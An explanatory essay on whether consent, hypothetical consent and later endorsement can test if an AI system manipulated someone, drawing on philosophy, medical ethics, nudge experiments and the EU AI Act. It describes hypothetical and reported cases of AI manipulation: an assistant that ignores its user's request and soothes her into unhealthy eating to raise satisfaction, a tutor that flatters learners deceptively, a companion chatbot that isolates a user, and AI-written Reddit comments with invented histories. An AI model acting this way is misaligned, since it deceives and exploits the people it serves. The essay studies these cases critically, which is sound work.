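# Consent and reflective endorsement as tests of whether an AI manipulated someone

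## What it means to test for manipulation by consent or endorsement

Manipulation is influence that wrongs a person or misuses their judgment. Influence, broadly, is any effect on what a person believes, wants or does, measured against a baseline such as what they would have thought had nobody intervened. Most influence is harmless and much of it is welcome, as when a teacher explains fractions. Manipulation can be difficult to distinguish from other influence, and one natural way to do so is to ask the person affected whether they agreed to it beforehand, whether they would have agreed had they known what was going on, and whether they approve of it now.

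*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can learn to manipulate people even if its designers never meant it to. One example is a recommender system, software that picks what a viewer sees next, whose objective is to keep people watching. It may do best by steering viewers into a long series of videos that they finish because they have already put so many hours into it, not because they enjoy it. There may be no intention to uncover in such a case, and even the people who built the software may not fully understand how it works, but the viewer can still answer questions.

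### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, persuasion can work through reasons that the other person weighs consciously, whereas manipulation often works covertly, by hiding the influencer's aims or exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses. Coercion is usually open, but it takes away the choice. A robber with a knife doesn't impair his victim's judgment; he relies on the victim seeing that it is sensible to hand over the wallet.

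Not everything between rational argument and threat is manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview makes no threat and offers no argument, since one good suit is little evidence of how they usually dress, but hardly anybody would call it manipulation. So philosophers have looked for a positive definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) sorts most of their proposals into three families.

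On one family of definitions, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. The standard example is a subliminal advertisement, imagined as far more effective than real ones, in which a message too brief to notice makes you buy a Coke without deliberating. Few everyday tactics bypass reason so completely, so many writers require only that the influence be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulated people are not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. But manipulation can be obvious, as in a guilt trip. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. Buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing and still feel drawn to the house. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is also too broad, because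 people accept most of what they hear from a credible source without deliberating about it, and nobody considers that manipulation.

Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which means getting someone to adopt a faulty belief, feeling or reason, as when Iago leads Othello into false beliefs and baseless jealousy. This definition fits gaslighting, where the target comes to distrust their own sound judgment, but it has trouble with nagging, since a parent who gives in may not have made any mistake. Trickery also seems to require someone who intends to trick. Klenk therefore doubts that the idea can cover software that tries out several versions of a web page and automatically keeps whichever sells most, since the winning page may be full of manipulative features that no one chose.

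The remaining family of accounts concerns pressure. Suppose a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, so this is not coercion, and she has told him nothing false. Most writers on such cases claim only that some manipulation takes this form.

Attempts at a better definition have not produced agreement. Some writers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers more cases but leaves unclear what the two have in common. Klenk's proposed criterion is indifference, meaning that a manipulator picks whatever means of influence works without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen think the concept is too varied for any strict definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records continuing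 disagreement among people who study AI over where legitimate influence stops and harmful manipulation starts.

### Identifying manipulation and judging it wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which influences are manipulative (the identification question) from the question of whether, when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). They need separate answers because few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong on balance. If an interrogator learns where a bomb is by playing on a captured terrorist's feelings, he has manipulated her, but he may well have been right to do so. One explanation is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed by other considerations.

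Consent can bear on either question. Carroll and colleagues use it to identify manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not assent. They think manipulation probably requires that the person be at least partly unaware of the influence. The political theorist Robert Goodin used a related idea in a 1980 test. He asked whether an interference was deceptive and whether it went against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning what one may suppose they want.

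Klenk considers consent as a way to evaluate manipulation, asking whether people can make it permissible by consenting to it. He mentions users who willingly adopt a health assistant that relies on effective but manipulative tactics. Such an assistant might go through a user's recent purchases and tell her to be ashamed of her last meal, and she might have signed up for exactly this. If consent serves to identify manipulation, the message is persuasion and no question about manipulation remains. The message is still manipulation if consent serves only to evaluate it, though her agreement may have made it acceptable. On the pro tanto view, the developer would then still have a reason to switch to gentler means if those would get the same result.

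Both uses have problems. The scheme of Carroll and colleagues seems to classify a teenager's nagging for a new phone as coercion, because the teenager nags openly and the parent who finally buys the phone has hardly given meaningful assent. Most people would call the nagging manipulation. The evaluating use avoids this result, but it requires some other way to identify manipulation first.

People also knowingly accept some manipulation. The philosopher Sarah Buss denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all of it, and points to courtship, which often involves, and may even require, behaviour that could fairly be called manipulative. Those who think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy can reply that it isn't wrongful when an autonomous person would consent to it, but this reply is itself a consent test.

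### Why ask the person at all

Tests of consent or endorsement rely on the judgment of the person affected, partly because it is their mind. If manipulation is bad for what it does to someone's control over their own beliefs and choices, that person has a say that no regulator or developer has. Outsiders who want to label a change harmful must also take a view on what is good for people, which quickly becomes political. Carroll and colleagues note that the trouble begins with the choice of baseline, because users might have drifted to the left or right without a recommender system, and someone has to decide whether that drift is a fair standard of comparison.

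The other attraction is that nobody has to draw up a list of forbidden tactics, which would be hard to write. As Klenk observes, "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or an ordinary reminder, and you can't tell which from the words alone. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company's Claude AI models should behave, makes the more general point that rules tend to miss situations their writers did not foresee. Asking the person can cover a tactic that no one has thought of yet. The same document acknowledges that clear rules are predictable and make violations easier to identify, and relying on people's verdicts gives up some of both advantages.

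Carroll and colleagues sketch how a platform might apply these tests. Meta could ask its users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender systems take the answer into account. It could also ask users who have changed whether they approve of the change. This would tie manipulation to what users say. It would still require value judgments, since a platform may have a direct interest in ignoring the answers, and people may state some wishes that nobody should carry out.

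### The three tests

The questions differ in when someone puts them and in who is there to answer.

| Test | Question asked | Who answers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Do you agree to this influence? | The person, as they are before it | Before the influence |
| Hypothetical consent | Would this person have agreed under stated conditions, such as full information? | Whoever estimates the person's answer | At any time |
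| Later endorsement | Do you approve of this influence? | The person, as they are after it | After the influence |

Hypothetical consent differs from the other tests because nobody actually gives it. It is a claim about what a person would have said, and that claim needs evidence. Later endorsement is any approval people express afterwards, however little thought they have given it. Reflective endorsement is a stricter version that people give after considering what the influence was and how it worked. For example, a user who gives an app five stars has given later endorsement. To give reflective endorsement, the user would have to learn how the app chose its messages, think it over, and still approve.

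### Alice and her assistant

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a formal model of preferences that change over time, describes a case in which the tests give different results. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than urging her to eat well. So it ignores her original request and supports her routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up genuinely content, and "final Alice", as the paper calls her, endorses the influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues then suppose that "initial Alice" would find the outcome horrifying and regard the influence as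 manipulative.

The definitions of manipulation do not settle the case. Nobody pressured Alice. Whether the assistant tricked her depends on whether its reassurance was warranted, which the story leaves open. If she never noticed that the soothing served a purpose, it may have bypassed her reason, but she may have noticed and been glad of it. Klenk's indifference criterion gives the clearest answer. Under it, the assistant manipulated Alice because it soothed her on the grounds that soothing raises satisfaction, whether or not she had any reason to worry less.

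The assistant's influence on Alice fails the test of prior consent. She had agreed quite firmly to let it interfere with her eating, but in the opposite direction.

Whether Alice would hypothetically consent depends on what we tell her. If we describe the outcome to initial Alice, she will refuse because she would find it horrifying. She might accept if we add that her illness is mild and that worrying harms her more than the food does, though neither detail is in the story. We also need to decide what baseline to compare against. Alice already ate unhealthily, and if she would have continued without an assistant, then the assistant changed how she feels about her diet more than it changed the diet.

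If the test is later endorsement, the influence passes, because final Alice sincerely approves of it. The objection is that the soothing she is judging also made her content, and she judges it in that state. Sincere approval is manufactured endorsement when it exists because of the influence being judged, or because of whoever exerted it. A test that accepts such approval will miss some manipulation.

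### Four things Alice might be approving

If Alice says she is happy with her assistant, she could mean several things. She may approve of the tactic, and think it fine to soothe a worried person who had asked for firmness. She may approve of the resulting choice, the burger. She may approve of the change in her values, because she used to care a great deal about her health, cares less now, and considers that an improvement. Or she may approve of a general policy, such as letting an assistant do whatever will leave its user most satisfied.

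People often approve of one aspect of an influence, such as its result, but not another, such as the method. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman called Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a man called Irving manipulates her into holding out. Tonya could be thankful that she stayed away and still resent how Irving went about it. Her values need not have changed, since leaving was her own decision. Similarly, a surgeon may know that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. A patient who recovers will probably be glad she had the operation, but she may not approve of the surgeon choosing the figure for its effect on her. People can also approve of a policy but not of its use in a particular case. A diner may support a cafeteria's practice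 of putting healthy dishes at eye level and still resent it on a day when he wants cake.

Approval of the tactic bears most directly on manipulation, because manipulation concerns how an influence treats a person's judgment. Approval of the choice mostly shows that the person does not feel worse off, which is not enough to show that the influence wasn't manipulative. Few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms someone. Philosophers still debate whether nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards a better option) are wrongfully manipulative even when they plainly help.

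Consent given beforehand has the same ambiguity. When Alice told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, she agreed to a policy but didn't specify the tactics. The assistant could have carried out the policy with a plain refusal, a lecture or a shaming message. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation also doesn't show whether the user was endorsing the tactic, the choice, the values or the policy. Finding out requires asking about each one separately, and if Alice never noticed the tactic, someone has to describe it to her first.

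## Asking for consent before the influence

Prior consent has one clear advantage over later approval, which is that the influence can't yet have shaped the answer. When Alice told her assistant to refuse unhealthy requests, it had not soothed her into contentment, so her instruction was a fair guide to what she wanted then. But consent can still be worthless if the person didn't understand the question or had no real choice about the answer. Medicine has dealt with these problems for decades, and its account of consent is a good place to start.

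### What makes consent valid

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King begin with five elements that most writers accept: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. They think the list describes hospital and court practice better than it defines consent. For example, a doctor about to have an operation may already understand it without anyone disclosing anything to her. They define informed consent as an autonomous authorisation, in which the person substantially understands the proposal, is substantially free from other people's control, and intentionally gives someone permission to go ahead.

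Authorising something is more than going along with it. A patient who submits because the doctor gave an order has not authorised the treatment. Authorisation also differs from satisfying an institution's rules. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a well-informed nineteen-year-old agrees to donate a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where people under twenty-one cannot consent to surgery. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. The opposite is probably more common online, where a click on "I agree" may satisfy a company's lawyers although the user hasn't authorised anything she could name.

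Suppose Omar is thinking of using a company's chatbot that will try to change his mind about nuclear power. At a minimum, he needs to know that the chatbot will try to influence him, and in which direction. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, a review of experiments on disclosed nudges, proposes these two facts as the core of any disclosure meant to prevent manipulation. Omar may also want to know who is behind the influence and which psychological mechanisms it uses. Disclosing the mechanisms is a particular problem with AI. If the company trained the chatbot by rewarding whatever changed the most minds, it may not know what tactics the chatbot has learned, and so may be unable to disclose them. The company could at least admit this, and Omar might reasonably refuse to use the chatbot for that reason alone.

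Capacity, which Faden, Beauchamp and King discuss as competence, determines whom it is appropriate to ask for consent. Legal age is only a rough guide to it, as Carol's case suggests, and an adult who usually has capacity can lose it for a night. A clinician can see that a patient is drunk or panicking, but a chatbot often has only typed text to go on. Omar may also be in a much worse state an hour into the conversation than when he agreed to it.

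Omar's consent also has to be voluntary. It would not be if he worked for a power company that made the chatbot part of compulsory staff training. The case is less clear if refusing only means losing access to a useful free product. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation also invalidates consent. To establish that Omar's consent was valid, we must therefore already know that nobody manipulated him into giving it, so prior consent can't be the only test for manipulation.

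Specificity and freedom to withdraw both fit the idea of authorisation, though neither is among the five elements. If Omar lends the company some of his authority over what happens to him, he has to know roughly how much he is lending, and he should normally be able to take it back. However, withdrawal works less well for beliefs than for most medical treatments. Someone who leaves a drug trial stops taking the drug, which usually clears from the body. Omar can close the chat, but he keeps the beliefs he acquired there. If he came to believe that the chatbot is honest and wise, he is also less likely to close the chat.

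### How specific consent must be

Broad consent can be valid. Faden, Beauchamp and King accept that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make all her treatment decisions. To do so, she must understand that she is giving the doctor permission to proceed, and that this makes her partly responsible for what follows.

Blanket terms of service seldom meet this standard. Many users don't read them, and a user who does may not realise that "personalising your experience" means the software will try to change her opinions. Even clear wording would leave a problem, since most people click to get to the product, without intending to authorise an influence on their thinking.

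At the other extreme, asking permission for every message would be unworkable, and users would soon click through the requests. A middle course is to ask users to agree to the subject and direction of the influence, the kinds of tactic, how long it will last and who benefits. For example, a smoker who sees a hypnotist doesn't need to approve each suggestion in advance, because he has agreed to suggestions against smoking. If the hypnotist also suggests that he book ten more sessions, the hypnotist has gone beyond what the smoker agreed to, even though the method is the same and the smoker did agree to hypnosis.

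An experiment on Reddit shows why the scope of an agreement matters. In 2025 it emerged that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts looked like those of ordinary members, and some used invented personal histories. The researchers did not ask the forum's users for their consent beforehand.

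These users did not consent to the study by asking strangers to change their minds, because they were inviting arguments from other people who meant what they wrote. They knew nothing about the AI or the study, so they could not refuse or withdraw. The lack of consent does not show that every comment was manipulative, because a sound argument is still sound when a machine writes it. The invented histories are harder to defend, because a reader who gave a comment extra weight for its writer's claimed experience relied on a false belief that the researchers' software created.

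### Agreeing to be manipulated

A smoker who goes to a hypnotist is asking for an influence meant to work without much deliberation on his part. Users who sign up for a motivational app that shames them into exercising do something similar. There is no obvious reason they can't validly consent to this. The conditions of consent apply to the act of agreeing, and a person can understand hypnosis, choose it freely and authorise it.

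Whether such consent removes the manipulation or only makes it no longer wrong depends on how we define manipulation. If manipulation has to be hidden, a user who knows what is coming may not be manipulated at all. But the philosopher Luc Bovens distinguishes transparency about a type of influence from transparency about each use of it. A user may know that her app uses guilt and still not recognise a message about her late father as an example.

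Under the other main definitions, consent makes manipulation acceptable but doesn't stop it from being manipulation. If manipulation is trickery, a magician still manipulates people who bought tickets to be fooled. If it is pressure, a writer who asks a friend to nag her about a deadline is still manipulated when the friend does.

For anyone reviewing an AI system, it is safer to assume that a person can consent to influence and still be manipulated. A reviewer who thinks consent rules out manipulation has no reason to examine the system's tactics once she finds that the person consented. If she records the tactics and the consent separately, she can check whether the consent covered what the system actually did.

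Consent to manipulation also has limits. An authorisation shifts some responsibility to the person who gives it, but, as Faden, Beauchamp and King note, only on the assumption that the other party acts with care. An app that keeps shaming a user about food after she has mentioned an eating disorder isn't acting with care. She also can't consent on behalf of others, such as a sister whom the app gets her to shame as well.

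### Whether disclosure spoils the tactic

Informed consent would have little practical use if telling people about a tactic always destroyed its effect. Bovens wrote that nudges "work best in the dark", and a 2011 House of Lords report accepted less than full disclosure partly because openness might make nudges less effective. Researchers have since tested whether disclosure weakens nudges, mostly with defaults, which are options that apply unless a person chooses something else.

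In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which states the treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers had already ticked the boxes, at random, either for prolonging life or for comfort. Some participants learned this before they filled in the form, and others only afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with no boxes ticked. The table gives the share of answers that favoured comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

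| When participants learned of the default | Form | Comfort default | Prolong-life default | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first form | First | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| Before the first form | First | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| After the first form | Second, no default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |
| Before the first form | Second, no default | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 |

A warning reduced the gap by a little under half. Among people who were warned, the effect on the first form was statistically significant for the average of the five treatments, but dialysis was the only individual treatment with a significant effect. Defaults had no effect on the broader question of whether participants wanted longer life or less suffering, and more than three-quarters of every group chose less suffering. This suggests that defaults mattered most where people had no firm view.

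Loewenstein and colleagues recruited an unusual group of Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers, whose average age was about 50, and nobody's care depended on their answers. They report recruiting 758 people but also report that 1,027 took part, and they don't explain the difference. Their warning was also unusually thorough, because it revealed that other participants had received the opposite default, so no one had reason to read the ticked boxes as expert advice.

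Michaelsen singles out a 2018 experiment by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues for its comparatively high stakes. They gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each, and the students could donate any part of it to climate protection. Students who saw no default gave €1.82 on average, while those who saw a default button for donating €8 gave €2.95. Students who were also told that the default might influence their decision gave €3.04. Those told instead that it was meant to encourage donations gave €2.92, and those told both gave €2.85. The differences among the groups that saw the default were not statistically significant.

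This is good evidence that the warning did not eliminate the default's effect, but weaker evidence that it didn't reduce it. The researchers calculated that they had about a 79% chance of detecting a difference of €1.15 between students who saw only the default and those who also saw the warning. The default had raised donations by €1.13. They could easily have missed a warning that halved this effect, roughly as in the study of advance directives. The groups that read about the purpose were also small, at 39 and 41 students.

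Michaelsen finds the same pattern across the wider literature, with few exceptions. In one of them, disclosure lowered the share of participants who donated part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to 50%. But he points out that giving people a disclosure doesn't always make them aware of the influence. In several studies, about half the participants or fewer could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. In another pair of studies, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option without a disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it with one. Some disclosures may also act as nudges. One message had a nominally larger effect on behaviour than the default it described.

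Knowing about an influence doesn't reliably protect people from it, so a developer can't assume that asking for consent openly would make the influence useless. For the same reason, a user who agrees because she expects to notice and resist the tactic may be mistaken about what she is agreeing to.

These results may not extend far beyond defaults and low stakes. A chatbot that talks to someone every evening for months has many more ways to influence him than a ticked box does. Disclosure would clearly ruin some tactics. "Only two seats left" stops working if you're then told that there are forty and that the claim was meant to hurry you. If a developer says it can't disclose a tactic without ruining it, the tactic may well depend on a similar mistake by the user.

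### Consent in small steps

A person can agree to every step of a process that she would have refused as a whole. The legal scholar Richard Delgado described this problem in recruitment by some religious groups. A newcomer may accept a dinner, then a weekend away, then a longer stay, and learn only gradually what membership involves. Delgado argued that she has the capacity to refuse at the start but lacks the knowledge, and that by the time she has the knowledge, the process has weakened her capacity. None of her agreements along the way is therefore informed consent to joining.

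A companion chatbot could produce the same sequence. A lonely user agrees to a daily conversation, then lets the chatbot read his messages so it can give better advice, then asks it which friends are good for him. A year later he sees hardly anyone. Each step was a small change from the week before, and he accepted it based on views that the earlier steps had helped form. The change looks large only when compared with his life before he installed the app.

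Staged consent can be valid. Students and newlyweds also commit step by step to lives they can't foresee, and few of them have been manipulated. Delgado's recruits are different because their recruiters know where the process leads and hide it from them. An AI system trained to maximise use may have no such plan, but it can still lead many people down the same path, and its developer can see this in usage records. The developer could then tell users at the start where the process usually leads, and ask them from time to time about the total change, not just the next step.

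### Binding a later self

Sometimes people consent in advance to stricter limits than they will want later. In Homer's story, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his orders when he hears the Sirens. Alice's request that her assistant refuse unhealthy food works the same way. Her request conflicts with the freedom to withdraw consent, because she makes it so that she can't cancel it whenever she is hungry.

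An agreement of this kind can include terms for cancelling it. Faden, Beauchamp and King mention rules that require a one-day wait between asking a patient for consent and carrying out the procedure. Alice could similarly agree that cancelling takes effect only after a day. The wait would probably outlast a passing craving but not a considered change of mind. She could also list exceptions in advance, such as new advice from her doctor.

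Alice's request set a policy but named no tactics, so the assistant should read it narrowly and not as permission to frighten her with invented statistics. If she asks for a burger anyway, her earlier consent is a reason to refuse, but it does not settle whether her earlier or current wish should prevail when she has permanently changed her mind.

### When the AI asks for consent itself

The circularity between consent and manipulation becomes a practical problem when the system that would influence someone also asks for their permission. It can choose when to ask, how to word the request and how to order the options. It can therefore sway the decision before the person is asked to consent, like the surgeon who quotes a survival rate for its effect on the patient. A chatbot can also use what it has learned about the user, and a company that trains it to increase sign-ups will reward whatever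 phrasing gets the most people to agree.

A warning about the phrasing would probably not be enough, because defaults still sway people who have been warned about them. A better approach is for the AI not to make the request itself. Someone other than the team responsible for sign-ups could write a fixed text, with no option preselected, and show it outside the conversation before the AI has had time to build trust. Refusing should take no more effort than agreeing, and the AI should not be able to reopen the question every evening until the person agrees.

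The developer can also test the request by randomly assigning some users to the AI's own wording and others to the neutral text, then comparing how many agree and how well each group understands what it agreed to. If far more people agree to the AI's version without understanding it any better, the developer has a reason to distrust their consent. Where no neutral request is possible, a panel of people whom the AI has not influenced might judge on users' behalf. A developer may also write disclosure rules into the AI, but neither measure is the user's own prior consent.

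### The European Union's rule

The European Union regulates manipulation mainly by its effects, and consent has a limited role. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. Someone must put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

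The baseline here is the decision the person would otherwise have made. The ban can apply even when neither the developer nor the company using the system intended to manipulate anyone, despite the word "purposefully", according to guidelines the European Commission published on 4 February 2025. The guidelines are non-binding, and authoritative interpretation is left to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

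None of the conditions makes consent a general defence. The ban also covers people who know about a technique but can't resist its effect, so their awareness is not a defence either. This fits the evidence that defaults still work after a warning.

Consent matters when deciding whether an influence is lawful persuasion, which the ban does not cover. Under the guidelines, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system is likely to be engaged in lawful persuasion if it operates transparently, facilitates free and informed consent, and complies with the relevant law. Valid consent is therefore some evidence in a company's favour, but the company still has to show what its system does.

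An earlier draft of the ban explicitly exempted subliminal techniques used in approved therapy, provided the people exposed to them had given specific informed consent. In the final Act, Recital 29, part of the explanatory preamble, protects lawful medical practices such as psychological treatment when they follow the applicable law and medical standards, for example by obtaining explicit consent. A clinic that uses an AI system for hypnosis would have a much better case under this recital than a fitness company with a similar product.

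Because the ban requires significant harm, it doesn't cover a good deal of manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum lists severity, scale, duration, reversibility and the vulnerability of those affected among the factors that determine whether harm is significant. An app that secretly uses guilt to make healthy adults jog more would probably not meet that threshold, even if none of them had agreed to it.

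## Estimating what an informed person would have agreed to

Prior consent can't always be obtained. A reviewer reading last year's chat logs can't go back and ask the users beforehand, and some influences stop working once people know about them. Psychologists face the second problem when they study how bystanders respond to emergencies. An assistant fakes something like a heart attack so that researchers can see who helps, and passers-by who knew it was an act would be unlikely to help. Clarke, in *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* (1999), cites a survey of more than 1,000 articles in four leading social psychology journals from 1959 to 1979, which found that 58% of the studies involved some deception.

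The usual substitute is hypothetical consent, meaning what the person would have agreed to under stated conditions. Those conditions can range from knowing one extra fact to having unlimited time to think. The more we change about the person, the more of their mistakes we can correct, but the harder it is to know what they would say or whether the answer is still theirs.

In a hypothetical case, Nadia is learning Portuguese with an AI tutor. For the first two weeks, the tutor leaves about half her mistakes uncorrected and praises her more than her answers deserve, because beginners who feel talented tend to keep going. Telling her would stop this from working, since she would discount the praise, so the tutor's developer has to estimate whether she would have agreed to this approach.

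### The same person, told the facts

The least ambitious version leaves Nadia as she is and supplies only the facts she lacks. *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* takes this approach when it equates what a research subject prefers, all things considered, with what she would choose if nobody had deceived her. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, as Clarke quotes it, allowed some deception, but never about significant aspects of a study that would affect people's willingness to take part, such as physical risks or unpleasant emotional experiences. A psychologist can't follow that rule without estimating what informed participants would have said. Clarke complains that "significant" is vague enough for researchers to ignore the restriction.

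Sometimes the estimate is easy. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving him box A doesn't really help him, because he would have asked for box B had he known. We can be confident about this because we know what Fred wants and he is wrong about only one fact.

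Nadia's aims are less simple. She wants to learn Portuguese, but she may also want to know how good she is. If she once gave up the piano because her teacher had flattered her, she would probably refuse inflated praise. If she likes her running partner to tell her she is doing brilliantly whatever her time, she might accept it. Without evidence of this kind, the developer can only guess what she would have agreed to.

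As with Alice, the answer also depends on what we tell Nadia. A fair description would mention that the company earns more when learners keep their subscriptions, but not how things turned out. If she hears that she will be fluent in two years, she may accept almost any tactic, and if she hears that she will embarrass herself at a job interview in Lisbon, she will probably refuse. Nobody knew either outcome when the course began, so we should tell her the chances of each as they stood then.

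The estimate is even harder to make when a tactic depends on ignorance. The informed Nadia can't be taken in by the praise, so she has to decide how the tutor may treat her when she doesn't know about the tactic. She might find the flattery harmless now that she can see through it, but still not want it used on her when she can't.

### A panel of similar people

If the developer can't ask Nadia, it can ask people like her. Milgram (1977), in *Subject Reaction*, called this presumptive consent. In his earlier experiments, he had led people to believe they were giving another participant electric shocks, to see how far they would obey. His doctoral student Mannucci (1977), in *Potential Subjects View Psychology Experiments*, approached the ethics of such research through the views of potential subjects. Milgram also sent his own participants a questionnaire afterward, but that is a test of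 later endorsement. Clarke discusses a similar proposal to presumptive consent, in which researchers ask random members of the group they plan to study, called "peer consultants", whether they and their peers would find a deception acceptable.

A panel has the advantage of using real people's answers, but they answer for themselves. Suppose the developer picks 100 people at random from those who have signed up for the Portuguese course but not started it, explains the tactic fully, and asks whether they would accept it. Seventy accept and thirty refuse.

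This is good evidence about learners as a group. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), so the share of all learners who would accept is probably between 61% and 79%. If the developer knows nothing else about Nadia, 70% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that she would have accepted.

A 70% chance that an informed learner would have agreed to an AI tutor's flattery doesn't mean that she would have agreed, and it isn't partial consent. If the tutor flatters 10,000 learners, about 3,000 will get treatment they would have refused, and the developer can't tell from the total which ones.

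More information about Nadia can change the estimate completely. Suppose the panel's answers divide as follows.

| Panel members | Accept | Refuse | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing for a language exam | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Not preparing for one | 68 | 12 | 85% |
| Everyone | 70 | 30 | 70% |

If Nadia has an exam in June, the same panel now suggests that she would have refused. So the estimate depends on who we count as similar to her, and we could also group people by age or by their experience with flattering teachers. Narrower groups resemble her more closely but are smaller, and the 10% figure comes from only twenty people.

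Clarke objects that almost every group has atypical members whose preferences the consultants won't anticipate, and who may suffer in ways their peers don't. A simple count also ignores how much people care, since the seventy may be almost indifferent while the thirty are appalled. Yudkowsky, writing about humanity's wishes rather than panels, suggests that a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might counter a weak, confused one among 60%. The developer could at least ask panel members how strongly they feel.

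Even if 99 out of 100 panel members accepted, that would not amount to Nadia's consent. A large majority may be enough to go ahead when the stakes are low and the effects are easy to undo, but a panel is often more useful for finding out who would refuse. The tutor could ask every new learner about upcoming exams, which would not reveal the flattery, and be honest from the start with those who have one. On the panel, 80 people would then still be flattered, 12 of them unwillingly, compared with 30 out of 100 before.

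### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that they wanted to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". They argued that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. These conditions go well beyond being told the facts, because nobody has unlimited cognitive abilities.

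*Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2016) argues that the phrase "as judged by themselves" shifts in meaning and only sometimes refers to a judgment people actually make. Thaler once saw his dinner guests filling up on cashews and took the bowl away, and they thanked him. They had apparently wanted to stop even while they were eating. Sugden accepts that people like this want the nudge, but he thinks they are less common than behavioural economists suppose. He imagines Jane, who is seriously overweight and knows what dieticians advise, and drafts eight reasons she might give for usually picking cake over fruit, such as that expert advice keeps changing, or that her grandparents were fat and lived to an old age. Only one of the eight admits to weakness of will, and he guesses that most people would prefer the others.

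At other times the phrase refers to what Jane would choose if she made no errors. Sugden says this assumes that inside each person is a rational agent with stable preferences, who deals with the world through an error-prone psychological shell. He finds no psychological basis for such an agent, and no independent way to identify the errors. When Thaler and Sunstein discuss obesity, they infer from its harm to health that many people must be reasoning badly about food, without considering Jane's own view of her diet.

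Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that many cases are straightforward. In one example, Luke has heart disease, wants to take his medication, sometimes forgets, and is glad when his doctor texts him. To test whether self-control problems are rare, Sunstein asked about 200 people online if they had any, and 70% said yes. Sugden answers that Sunstein asked about any issue "large or small", and first told people that many others believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. Sugden would rather count the people who sign up for restraints. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, a "panic button" led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. That probably understates the problem, since people can know they gamble too much and never press the button.

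The harder cases involve people whose preferences depend on how someone presents the options. Sunstein describes Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, but not if his doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein concedes that Thomas's own judgment won't decide between these two choices, and suggests looking directly at his welfare or at what informed people usually pick when they choose actively. Sugden points out that Thomas's judgment depends on the context, so it can't determine which context he should choose in.

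Sugden is right that what an informed Thomas would choose has no answer until somebody decides how to inform him, and that decision may determine what he would choose. Looking at what other informed people choose amounts to consulting another panel. That may be a sensible basis for a hospital's policy, but Thomas could be one of the thirty.

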